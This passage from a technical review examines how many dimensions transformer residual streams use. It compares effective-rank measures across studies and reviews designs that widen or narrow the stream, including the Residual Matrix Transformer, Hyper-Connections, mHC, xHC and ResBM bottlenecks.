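$$\sum_i \sigma_i \approx 126.5, \qquad \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \approx 8.895, \qquad \sum_i \sigma_i^4 \approx 1.645.$$

The entropy is 8.0515 for the singular values and 6.0664 for their squares. The three formulas therefore give

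$$e^{8.0515} \approx 3{,}139, \qquad e^{6.0664} \approx 431, \qquad \frac{8.895^2}{1.645} \approx 48.$$

The table lists three other measures used in this research. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any single direction.

| Measure | Value | Share of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 4,096 | 100% |
| Unsquared effective rank | 3,139 | 77% |
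| Directions needed for 95% of the variance | 2,626 | 64% |
| Squared effective rank | 431 | 11% |
| Participation ratio | 48 | 1.2% |
| Stable rank | 8.9 | 0.2% |

These values are all correct, but they differ because the measures treat the smaller directions differently. The 48 largest directions hold half of the variance, and the other 4,048 hold the rest. The participation ratio mostly leaves out those 4,048, while unsquared effective rank mostly counts them.

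A single extreme direction makes the measures differ even more. Suppose the activations spread equally over 4,095 directions, and one further direction has 100 times the standard deviation of each of the others. The unsquared effective rank is still about 3,760, but the squared version falls to about 20 and the participation ratio to 2. Trained models have something like this, since a few coordinates of the stream take extreme values on some tokens.

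### Ten million tokens

Wang and colleagues used unsquared effective rank. They collected 10 million activation vectors from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, on a large mixture of web pages, code and papers. They excluded any vector whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, to keep outliers from inflating a few directions.

The stream had an effective rank of 3,611, or 88 percent of its width, and the attention layer's output had an effective rank of about 2,500, or 61 percent. Results were similar a quarter of the way through the model (3,664 for the stream and 2,351 for attention) and three quarters of the way through (3,634 and 2,654). Across five separate samples of 10 million vectors, the values for attention had a standard deviation of 0.4 dimensions, so sampling error isn't a concern.

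Measured by effective rank, the heads of one layer write along fewer independent directions than the oversubscription ratio $R$ implies. $R$ counts all 4,096 output dimensions of the heads in a Llama 3.1 8B layer. Wang and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks some directions of the heads' combined output far more than others. They suggest that different heads also write to overlapping subspaces. MLP outputs showed no such shortfall, with effective ranks around 90 percent.

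The loss test produced a similar ordering. To recover 99 percent of the loss, the attention output needed 39.1 percent of its directions, the MLP output 95.3 percent, and the stream 96.9 percent, or about 3,970 of 4,096.

The three percentages don't reflect an equal standard. Zeroing the stream does far more damage than zeroing one layer's output, which makes a high score easier to reach, as it did for GPT-4's dictionary. If zeroing the stream raised the loss by 10, recovering 99 percent of that increase would still leave the loss 0.1 above normal. The standard for the stream was therefore probably looser in absolute terms, yet the model needed nearly every direction to meet it. This is the best evidence here that a trained model uses its stream densely.

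The result is less general than the headline figure of 90 percent suggests. Wang and colleagues also list effective ranks for the middle layers of other models, and the stream's share varies widely:

| Model and text | Width | Stream | Attention output | Stream's share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, mixed English text | 2,560 | 2,327 | 1,670 | 91% |
| Pythia 160M, mixed English text | 768 | 662 | 434 | 86% |
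| GPT-2 small, mixed English text | 768 | 656 | 515 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 3,140 | 2,356 | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B, code | 4,096 | 2,000 | 2,410 | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B, mixed English text | 2,560 | 990 | 1,122 | 39% |

In the last two rows, the stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output, which contradicts the paper's claim that attention is always the lowest. A few very large directions could lower the stream's effective rank even if the model still uses the others, as in the example with one extreme direction. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether that is the reason.

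### A few hundred prompts

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports much lower values for 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths from 2,880 to 8,192. (Guda is not the Guha who estimated how many directions a stream can hold.) Guda divides each stream vector into perpendicular parts. The first part is the component along the prediction direction, which is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. Guda removes this component, then the directions in which the remaining vectors vary most from prompt to prompt, then a further group of high-variance directions. What is left, called the remainder, still spans thousands of dimensions.

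On short questions with one-token answers, the top group of directions had an average participation ratio of 4.0 in the ten instruction-tuned models. The next group averaged 10.5, and the remainder ranged from 33 to 65. None of these values grew with width. Llama 70B is twice as wide as Llama 8B, but its remainder had a participation ratio of 36, compared with 40 for Llama 8B.

The single-digit values depend on both the method and the prompts. Guda calculates the participation ratio of a set of vectors, keeps that many of the top directions, and then calculates the participation ratio again within that group. For the worked spectrum above, this would keep the top 48 directions and give 12. The result is bound to be small whenever the variance is concentrated, even if the spectrum has a long tail.

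Each prompt also contributes only one vector, taken at its last token. Once their average is subtracted, $n$ vectors span at most $n-1$ dimensions. The sets contain 224 constrained questions, 96 story openings and 84 prompts in various languages and formats, so the measured dimensions can't exceed 223, 95 and 83, however wide the model is and however many dimensions it uses.

The measured values are well below 223, so this limit alone doesn't explain them. The questions probably matter more, because the set was built to have little variety. It consists of 14 questions, each in 16 versions that combine four two-way changes of wording and format. If the question and each change affected the stream independently, the 224 vectors would vary along only $13 + 4 = 17$ directions. Interactions between them could add more.

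With story openings, the average for the top group rose from 4.0 to 13.6. The three mixture-of-experts models had the highest values, with Mixtral 8×7B highest at 23.4. Guda suggests that switching between experts may add variety to the stream, although Mixtral's value also varied widely between layers. Width again made no consistent difference. Guda concludes that this number depends on the variety of the prompts rather than the capacity of the model, and the experiment supports that.

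As further evidence, Guda cites Cheng and colleagues, whose estimate of "intrinsic dimension" stayed around 10 across three OPT models as width rose from 1,024 to 4,096. Intrinsic dimension counts how many ways a point can move while staying among its neighbours. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it winds through all 4,096 dimensions of a stream, so a low value doesn't mean the data would fit in a narrow stream.

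### The low-variance remainder still matters

Guda also tested whether the models needed the remainder. One intervention, early in the network, randomly shuffled the remainder's coordinates and flipped their signs, keeping its length the same. The distance between the next-token distributions with and without this change averaged 2.8 nats. Halving the remainder's length without changing its direction had an effect of only 0.047 nats.

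In longer outputs on the varied prompts, shuffling left 6 percent of the responses unchanged and halving left 39 percent. Most of the altered responses were still coherent. In another experiment, Guda replaced the remainder at each step with its value from the previous step, and every response differed from the original within the first two tokens.

The remainder carries information that the model uses, despite its low variance per dimension. But these interventions disturb thousands of dimensions at once, so they don't show how many of those dimensions matter. They also disturb much of the average vector, which later layers may depend on even though it is the same for every prompt and so contributes no variance.

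Individually, high-variance directions matter more. Rotating the four or so directions in the top group had an effect of 0.052 nats, about the same as halving thousands of dimensions in the remainder. When Guda repeated such rotations at every step, those in the top group changed the response after about one token on average, while those in the 33 to 51 strongest directions of the remainder changed it after six or seven tokens.

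### How many input directions reach the output

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the derivative matrix of each block in three models, at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They multiplied the matrices together and took the squared effective rank of the product. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. In Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 blocks and a width of 2,560, it was 5.9.

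Training causes much of this concentration. An untrained copy of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with the same width as Llama 3.1 8B, had a value of about 326, while the trained model had about 42. To save computation, Fernando and Guitchounts kept at most 512 singular values in these products, so the untrained copy's true value could be higher than 326. The trained values are too far below 512 for the limit to explain them.

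They also tested whether the overall strength of the layers' effects alone could produce the concentration. In Llama, they took the part of each derivative matrix that its eigenvalues don't determine and replaced it with random numbers of the same total size. The effective rank rose from about 7 to 216, so the concentration depends on the particular structure that training produces.

Fernando and Guitchounts say the result means that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the end. They add that this limits how many independent features can travel from the embedding to the logits. Effective rank can't support that conclusion, because it measures only how much each direction is magnified relative to the others. If a network magnifies seven directions a hundredfold and passes the other 4,089 on unchanged, its squared effective rank is about 12, even though a change in any direction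 reaches the end no smaller than it started. The magnified directions could still make the others negligible when the model normalises the stream, but that depends on how strongly each input varies along them.

The calculation also leaves out context. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block on one token by itself, so its attention heads could copy only from that token. In real text, most of what the heads write comes from other positions. Even a complete derivative from the first layer to the last would describe what happens to the initial embedding, not how much the layers add. A stream could be full of information about context and still be almost insensitive to small changes in the current token's embedding.

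Another of their results suggests that different layers rely on different directions, so the strongest effects of successive blocks don't all pass through one small shared subspace. They compared the 64 directions in which one block's output responds most strongly with the 64 to which the next block is most sensitive. In Llama the overlap averaged 0.016, the same as random directions would give.

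### Models that use as many dimensions as the data needs

In small artificial problems, researchers know how many dimensions a good solution requires. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by five independent hidden processes. At each step, the model saw a single token that combined the outputs of all five. Each process has three latent dimensions, and tracking the model's uncertainty about it takes two numbers. Tracking the processes separately therefore takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions, while tracking every combination takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

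With a width of 120, the model used many more dimensions at first, but after training about 10 held 95 percent of the variance. The five processes occupied perpendicular subspaces. A stream of width 120 is too narrow for all 242 dimensions, but Shai and colleagues report similar results at a width of 480, which is wide enough. The model apparently left most of the stream unused because the task didn't require more dimensions.

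They also trained models on processes that weren't fully independent, so tracking them separately lost some information. These models still began with the smaller representation, then slowly added dimensions. The number of dimensions in use can therefore depend on how long a model has trained as well as the task.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other's actions. For two agents with three internal states each, one of which chooses between three actions, their formulas give 26 dimensions for a joint representation and 10 for a separate one. They report that the number of dimensions the model uses grows linearly with the number of agents rather than exponentially. They also replaced the information in one agent's subspace with information from a different sequence. The model's predictions moved about 98 percent of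 the way to those implied by the new information, so the model was using that subspace.

These models handle a few variables that are always relevant. A language model handles a vast number of properties, most of them irrelevant to any one token, so it might fill a much wider stream. The experiments still show that training doesn't fill a stream just because there is room.

The 2021 remark that the embedding and unembedding occupy a small fraction of the stream is consistent with the high effective rank that Wang and colleagues found in the middle of Llama, because many attention heads and neurons have written to the stream by that point. The initial embeddings could occupy a few hundred dimensions and the later outputs most of the others.

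### Which disagreements are real

Part of the gap between 3,611 and 40 comes from the use of different formulas. If the singular values of Llama's stream followed a power law, an unsquared effective rank of 3,611 would mean that they fell as about $i^{-0.38}$. The same spectrum would have a squared effective rank of about 1,570 and a participation ratio of about 290. The true spectrum may have a different shape, but the same activations can easily give a result near 90 percent of the stream's width under one formula and below 10 percent under another.

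The data accounts for more of it. For $n$ independent, roughly normal samples, the measured participation ratio is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1/\text{PR} + 1/n}.$$

If the true value were 290, a sample of 224 tokens would give about 126. The comparison with 40 is inexact because Guda's questions are repetitive and because the prediction direction and the two high-variance groups were removed, but the studies' different results don't have to mean that the models differ.

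Some researchers also calculate the rank separately for each prompt. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied 14 models on multiple-choice questions, using a matrix of covariances between token positions. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance between stream dimensions over the same tokens, so its effective rank is the squared effective rank of the stream within that prompt. The rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose, which Eliasof calls a low-rank bottleneck. A prompt of 100 tokens can't have a rank above 99, so such a bottleneck is weak evidence about whether the stream as a whole is short of space. It could also result from a few tokens with unusually long vectors.

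In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) averaged the spectra of 300 examples before calculating the stream's effective rank. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it hides whether different examples use different directions. If one text uses 10 directions and another uses 10 different ones, averaging their spectra gives a rank of 10, while pooling their tokens would give about 20.

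The derivative study measures how strongly the stream's final state responds to changes in its first state, so 6.7 doesn't contradict 3,611. A stream can hold thousands of dimensions of information even if its final state responds strongly to only a few such changes.

Other differences remain when the formula and the data are the same. Attention outputs in Llama 3.1 8B spread over fewer directions than the stream does. On the same collection of text, the stream's effective rank is 88 percent of its width in Llama 3.1 8B and 39 percent in Qwen3 4B. This is a real difference in activations, but the lower figure could mean that Qwen3 4B leaves much of its stream unused or only that its activations are enormous along a few directions.

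### Variance is a poor guide to use

A later layer can respond strongly to a direction with little variance, because its response also depends on the size of its read weights. Suppose we halve what every component writes along one direction and double all the weights that read from it. Apart from a small effect on normalisation, the model's predictions stay the same, but the variance along that direction falls to a quarter of its original value. Repeating this for other directions changes the effective rank without changing what the model does.

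Rare features have low variance even when they are important. A feature that is 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.01. One that is 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.25, or 25 times as much. If the rare feature marks a particular chemical or programming error, the model may depend on it completely in the few texts where it occurs, even though it would barely change the participation ratio.

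The direction that determines the next token can also lie mostly outside the high-variance directions. Guda found that this prediction direction made an average angle of about 84 degrees with them on the constrained questions and about 87 degrees on the story openings. At 84 degrees, only about 1 percent of its squared length lies within the high-variance subspace. A random direction in a stream of width 4,096 would make an angle of about 87 degrees with any fixed set of 12 directions, so the result isn't evidence that the prediction direction is specially protected. Still, an analysis confined to the high-variance directions would miss nearly all of the prediction direction.

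### Rank and room

High effective rank doesn't show that the stream is full. A stream could have 4,096 perpendicular features, all equally common, with exactly one active on each token. After subtracting the average, the activations would spread equally over 4,095 directions, so every measure of rank would be almost at its maximum. Yet each token would carry only one feature, without interference and with room for many more. Independent noise in every coordinate would also give full rank without carrying any useful signal.

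These measures also can't detect superposition, because none can exceed the width. An effective rank of 3,611 is compatible with 3,611 features or with 3 million. It doesn't show how many features are active at once, which determines the interference in a reading.

A stream with low rank can still be crowded with signals. The toy network that stored five features as a pentagon had a rank of 2. The same pentagon could lie in one plane of a stream 4,096 wide, and its features would interfere just as much despite the 4,094 unused dimensions. The low rank would then mean that training had not spread the signals out, even though space was available.

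The loss test avoids some of these problems because it measures how much the model's performance drops when directions are removed. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues could remove only about 3 percent of the directions, starting with those of lowest variance, and still recover 99 percent of the loss. But the later layers had been trained to read all 4,096 dimensions and were not retrained after the removal. A model trained with a narrower stream might arrange the same signals differently and lose much less performance.

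## What happens when the stream is made wider or narrower

If bandwidth is scarce, widening the stream should lower a model's loss even when nothing else changes, and narrowing it should raise the loss. Widening the stream of an ordinary transformer doesn't test this, because it also enlarges every weight matrix. The finding that loss falls roughly as $1/d$ has the same problem. A fair test requires a design that lets the stream grow while the layers stay the same size.

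### A stream stored as a matrix

The Residual Matrix Transformer (RMT), which Mak and Flanigan designed for this purpose, replaces the stream vector with a matrix $X$ of $D_k$ rows and $D_v$ columns. Suppose an attention head has computed its usual output $z$, a vector of $D_v = 64$ numbers. An ordinary transformer would expand $z$ to the width of the stream with the matrix $W_O$. The RMT instead gives the head a learned key $w$, a vector of $D_k$ numbers, and adds the outer product of the two to the stream:

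$$X \;\leftarrow\; X + w\,z^\top.$$

A later head reads with a key $r$ of its own. If earlier components have written vectors $z_p$ with keys $w_p$, the head receives

$$r^\top X \;=\; \sum_p (r\cdot w_p)\,z_p,$$

so it gets each stored vector in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The MLP keeps its ordinary weight matrices. It reads 12 vectors of 64 numbers in the smaller models, joins them into one vector of 768, and writes its output back as 12 vectors.

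Lengthening the keys of an RMT enlarges its stream. The keys hold few of the model's weights, so doubling the stream in an RMT with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium increases parameters and computation by less than 1 percent each.

Mak and Flanigan trained four transformers with 49 to 405 million parameters and four matching RMTs with 46 to 305 million. They describe the RMTs' streams as 2.5 to 4 times as large as the transformers'. An appendix table lists keys of length 896 and 1,024 for the two largest RMTs, which would make their streams 48 and 64 times as large. These lengths are probably a mistake, because they equal the widths of the matching transformers.

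The largest transformer reached a training loss of 3.03. The table shows what each design needed to get there.

| | Transformer | RMT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 million | 305 million | −25% |
| Computation (operations) | $1.18 \times 10^{19}$ | $4.97 \times 10^{18}$ | −58% |
| Training tokens | 6.04 billion | 3.55 billion | −41% |
| Time (seconds) | 186,000 | 194,000 | +4% |

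Only the saving in tokens could come from the wider stream. Replacing the attention matrices with keys gives the RMT fewer parameters and cuts its computation per token by 28 percent. The RMT still took longer to train because each step took 7.17 seconds instead of 4.06, which Mak and Flanigan blame on unoptimised code.

When both models trained on 6 billion tokens, the RMT's loss was 2.91. It also did better on all nine of the further tests, although the gains in accuracy were small, from 0.9 to 3 percentage points. This run took 77 percent longer than the transformer's. (The published figure of 43 percent is the difference as a share of the longer time.)

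### Changing only the size of the stream

Mak and Flanigan ran another experiment that tests bandwidth much better. They trained six RMTs with about 135 million parameters, differing only in the length of their keys, which gave streams of 384, 768, 1,536, 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 numbers. Parameters and computation differed by less than 1 percent between the smallest and the largest. The loss fell with every increase in stream size. The model with 4,096 numbers matched the final loss of the one with 768 using 25 percent fewer tokens and 23 percent less computation.

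If we count heads and neurons as before, the oversubscription ratio $R$ fell from 120 in the narrowest model to about 11 in the widest. Interference should have fallen too, because two random keys of length 12, the length for a stream of 768 numbers, typically overlap by 0.29, while two of length 64 overlap by about 0.13. The power of the noise in a typical reading is therefore about a fifth as large in the widest model. Saving a quarter of the training tokens is useful, but it is a modest gain for such a large reduction in crowding.

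Easier training seems to explain little of the gain. Networks train more easily if signals keep roughly the same size as they pass through each layer, in both directions. The researchers calculated that, at the start of training, the RMT does better on this than the transformer in three of the four operations they compared, all except the attention layer's writes. If this explained the results, an RMT with an ordinary-sized stream should also beat a transformer. With 768 numbers in both streams, it barely did, reaching a loss of 3.42 against the transformer's 3.43.

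This control rules out a large general advantage for the RMT, but not every effect on training. Signal size depends on key length, so the six models also started with differently scaled signals. The models were also small and trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens. Still, these results are the most direct evidence that a larger stream itself helps.

### Several streams in parallel

Hyper-Connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, widen the stream in a different way, by keeping $n$ ordinary streams of width $d$ for each token. The four-vector stream of DeepSeek-V4 is a version of this design. If the streams are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and $F$ is the layer, the whole update, as Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) give it in *mHC*, is

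$$s_i \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} B_{ij}\,s_j \;+\; c_i\,F\!\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j s_j\Big).$$

Here $a$ holds the read weights, $B$ is the mixing matrix and $c$ holds the write weights. The model calculates all three from the streams, so they change from token to token. *GHC* (2026) points out that this takes very few parameters. In DeepSeek's version, with four streams of width 4,096, the matrices used to calculate $a$, $B$ and $c$ have about 390,000 entries per layer, equal to 0.2 percent of the number of weights in one of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP layers. Extra parameters are therefore unlikely to explain any gain.

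Unrestricted mixing makes large models unstable. A signal from an early layer passes through one mixing matrix after another, and if each enlarges it slightly, the effects multiply. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues found that the combined matrices could magnify a signal by up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps.

Their remedy, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), allows only matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Such a matrix can average and rearrange the streams but can't enlarge them overall, and the same is true of any product of these matrices. To produce one, the model starts with positive entries and alternately rescales the columns and the rows, 20 times in all. The result only approximately meets the constraint, but the largest magnification still fell to about 1.6.

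With four streams, the 27-billion-parameter model ended training with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary version's. It also scored higher on all eight benchmarks, for example 63.4 compared with 59.0 on MMLU and 53.8 compared with 46.7 on GSM8K.

Other researchers report gains of nearly the same size. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters. *xHC* (2026) covers models with 10 and 18 billion parameters. All the mHC models below have four streams.

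| Model size | Loss, one stream | Loss, mHC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion (*xHC*) | 2.029 | 2.004 | 0.025 |
| 15 billion (Zhang) | 1.678 | 1.659 | 0.019 |
| 18 billion (*xHC*) | 1.799 | 1.776 | 0.023 |
| 27 billion (DeepSeek) | not given | not given | 0.021 |

The losses aren't comparable between rows because the data differ, but the improvement is steady and persists in models far larger than the RMTs. Quadrupling the storage lowers the loss by only about 1 percent.

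### Which part of the design helps

To find the source of the gain, Xie and colleagues started with fixed weights and let the model learn one more set at each step. Learning the mixing matrix lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned read weights brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding learned write weights brought it to 0.027. They concluded that the exchange of information between streams mattered most.

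That order of testing could not show how well the read and write weights do without mixing. Zhang and colleagues found that learned read and write weights with no mixing gave a loss of 1.660, against 1.659 for mHC and 1.678 for a single stream. Unconstrained mixing lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.657, but it risks instability. They also found that unconstrained mixing with fixed read and write weights did about as well as mHC. Either mechanism alone seems to be enough, which fits the earlier finding that the mixing matrix in DeepSeek-V4-Flash stays close to the identity.

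Extra storage has no effect on what the model computes unless the model can treat the streams differently. Xie and colleagues' test starts from a model in which every layer reads all four streams equally, writes the same output to each and never mixes them. The streams begin as copies of the same embedding, so they stay identical, and the model is an ordinary transformer that stores everything four times.

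### Parallel streams as connections between layers

The version without mixing has a simple mathematical form. Each stream is a running sum, so Zhang and colleagues can write the input to layer $j$ as its reading of the starting streams plus a weighted sum of all the earlier outputs:

$$\text{input}_j \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{j,i}\,s_i^{(0)} \;+\; \sum_{k<j} (a_j\cdot c_k)\,y_k.$$

Here $y_k$ is the output of layer $k$, $a_j$ holds the read weights of layer $j$, and $c_k$ holds the write weights of layer $k$. In an ordinary transformer, the coefficient of every $y_k$ is 1, so each layer reads the outputs of all earlier layers. With two streams, layer $k$ could write only to the first and layer $j$ could read only from the second. The coefficient would then be 0, and layer $k$ would not interfere with layer $j$. In practice the weights can get close to 0 without reaching it.

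Parallel streams therefore store more numbers and let each layer read selectively from earlier layers. With $n$ streams, the table of weights that each layer gives to earlier layers has a rank of at most $n$, so four streams allow only a limited set of weightings. Allowing any weighting could require as many streams as there are layers.

MUDDFormer, a 2025 design by Xiao and colleagues, aims for that freedom directly by connecting each layer to many earlier ones, with connection weights that depend on the input. *KromHC* (2026) lists it with Hyper-Connections and the RMT as attempts to widen the stream. Kimi K3's weighted combinations of block sums are a compromise that takes less memory, since the model keeps one vector per block rather than one per layer. Mak and Flanigan note that most designs that combine the outputs of many layers are impractical to train across several GPUs, because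 those outputs have to be sent between devices. The RMT would be such a design if one multiplied out its keys and ignored normalisation.

Adding connections doesn't always improve a model. Mak and Flanigan also trained three older designs that alter how the stream combines layer outputs but leave its width at 768. The ordinary transformer had a loss of 3.43 in this comparison. The Highway Transformer, which learns how much of each layer's output to carry forward, reached 3.41 with 19 percent more parameters. The other two did worse than the transformer, at 3.47 and 3.54. An RMT with a stream of 2,048 numbers reached 3.38 with 16 percent fewer parameters than the transformer.

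Letting each layer choose which earlier outputs it reads makes the gains from parallel streams harder to interpret. A layer that ignores most earlier outputs receives less interference, as expected if the stream is overcrowded. But the choice also changes how strongly training signals reach each earlier layer, which could help even if the stream had plenty of room. None of these experiments separates the two effects.

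### Beyond four streams

If the residual stream were badly short of space, adding more than four streams should help too. *xHC* tests this with mHC models of up to 32 streams. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, going from four streams to 16 lowered the loss by only 0.006 and increased computation by 32 percent. In a model with 10 billion parameters, the loss was 2.029 with one stream, 2.004 with four and 1.998 with 16.

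*xHC* attributes the poor return to a shortage of new information. A layer writes the same output vector to every stream and can vary only the amount. As a result, many streams end up with similar contents. The researchers added filters that blend a layer's output with its outputs at the preceding few tokens, to give the streams more to store. With 16 streams, this lowered the loss from 1.998 to 1.984, and the benefit grew with the number of streams.

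Diminishing returns would also appear if interference were inversely proportional to the size of the stream. Suppose part of the loss is $A/n$, where $n$ is the number of streams and $A$ is a constant. Going from one stream to four removes $\tfrac34 A$, and going from four to 16 removes $\tfrac{3}{16}A$, a quarter as much. The observed drops of 0.025 and 0.006 fit this well and imply an $A$ of about 0.033, so even an unlimited number of streams would lower the loss by only 0.008 compared with four. Two differences between rounded numbers are weak evidence for this formula, but if it holds, lack of room in the stream accounts for less than 2 percent of this model's loss.

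The filters took the loss below 1.996, the lowest this formula allows for any number of streams, so they must add something besides storage. Information from neighbouring tokens may be useful in itself. Because the full xHC design combines the filters with 16 streams, updating only four of them at each layer, it is a poor test of bandwidth. It is still an effective design. At 18 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 40.6 with an ordinary stream, 44.8 with mHC and 48.8 with xHC. Most of the gain remained when the researchers switched to Muon, a newer optimiser.

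### Parallel streams in released models

Several developers now use wider streams. *DeepSeek-V4* uses mHC in both of its models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four streams and a modified write scale, because repeated amplification could otherwise produce extreme activations in a deep network. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4 preview uses the version without mixing.

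DeepSeek-V4 changed the attention layers and the optimiser as well as the residual stream, so comparing it with earlier DeepSeek models can't isolate how much the stream contributes. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most methods for studying a model's internals are designed for a single stream and don't transfer directly to models with several, which makes it harder to find out what the extra streams hold.

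Extra streams slow training mainly by adding data movement rather than arithmetic. For each layer and token, an ordinary transformer reads and writes about $3d$ numbers to maintain the stream. A simple version of Hyper-Connections with four streams moves about $34d$. Zhang and colleagues found that an efficient version of mHC increased training time by 7 to 27 percent, though it added less than 1 percent to the computation. Their own version, SimpleHC, drops the mixing and calculates the weights for four layers at once. It increased training time by 2.4 percent at the largest width they tested and performed about as well as mHC.

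### Removing dimensions from a finished model

The simplest way to narrow a stream is to delete part of it after training. The rotation proof by Thrash and colleagues makes this possible. Researchers can rotate the stream so that its coordinates are ordered from most to least variance, without changing the model's predictions. They can then delete the last coordinates, along with the rows and columns of the weight matrices that connect to them. Deleting a quarter of the width removes about a quarter of the weights in every matrix connected to the stream. SliceGPT, an early pruning method, works this way.

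Variance is an imperfect guide to which directions can be removed. Thrash and colleagues describe their pruning method as "output-aware", which suggests that a better criterion is how much removing a direction changes the model's output.

The loss test by Wang and colleagues suggests that very little of the stream can be removed without raising the loss, but they measured the effect of a sudden cut and didn't retrain the model afterwards. To find out how wide a stream a model needs, researchers have to narrow it before or during training.

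### Training with a narrow passage between blocks

Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, narrowed the stream between blocks so that they could train one model on computers connected by ordinary internet links. Each computer runs a few layers and sends the stream to the next. Their Residual Bottleneck Model has about 2 billion parameters, eight blocks and a width of 4,096, but it sends only 40 or 32 numbers per token from one block to the next, a compression of about 100 or 128 times.

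At the end of a block, a small network called an encoder reduces the MLP's output to 32 numbers. The model adds these to the first 32 coordinates of the stream and discards the other 4,064. In the next block, a decoder expands the 32 that remain to 4,096 numbers for the attention layer to read. The stream restarts as the same 32 numbers followed by zeros, and the attention layer adds its output to it. The first 32 coordinates therefore keep a running sum through the whole model, which helps training signals reach the early layers. Aboudib and colleagues cite earlier work in which simpler bottlenecks between blocks badly slowed training.

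After 26 billion training tokens, they compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better:

| Numbers sent between blocks | Training algorithm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | AdamW | 21.75 |
| 40 | Muon | 21.60 |
| 32 | Muon | 21.77 |

Taken at face value, this is a serious problem for the overcrowding argument. If the heads in each block have 4,096 outputs in total, as in a standard Llama design, the first half of the model has 512 head outputs for each of the stream's 32 numbers, before counting any neurons. At 16 bits each, 32 numbers hold at most 512 bits, which is too few to specify 100 arbitrary features out of a million.

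The comparison is not fair, however, because the compressed models were trained with Muon and the uncompressed one with AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues found that Muon trains the uncompressed model faster, but they kept the AdamW baseline partly to match earlier research. An uncompressed model trained with Muon might well have beaten all three. The encoders and decoders also increased the parameter count by 3.3 percent.

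A shorter experiment trained all the models with the same algorithm, AdamW. After 12 hours, the uncompressed model had a loss of 3.86, while the compressed models had losses of 4.10 with 40 numbers and 4.05 with 32, even though the compressed models had processed slightly more text. Narrowing the stream therefore hurt at this stage, but the gap might have closed later, because the uncompressed model also learned faster at first in the longer runs. The narrower bottleneck had a lower loss than the wider one, so differences of 0.05 may be noise.

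The limit of 32 numbers per token is also less restrictive than it sounds, because the next block's attention heads can read the 32 numbers from every earlier position. At the thousandth token, they have up to 32,000 numbers to draw on. Within each block, the attention layer passes its output to the MLP through the full 4,096 dimensions. Eight very large blocks also need to pass much less information between them than the 80 or more layers of many large models do. Aboudib and colleagues leave larger models to future work, so it remains unknown whether a deep model could learn to pass so little from each block to the next.
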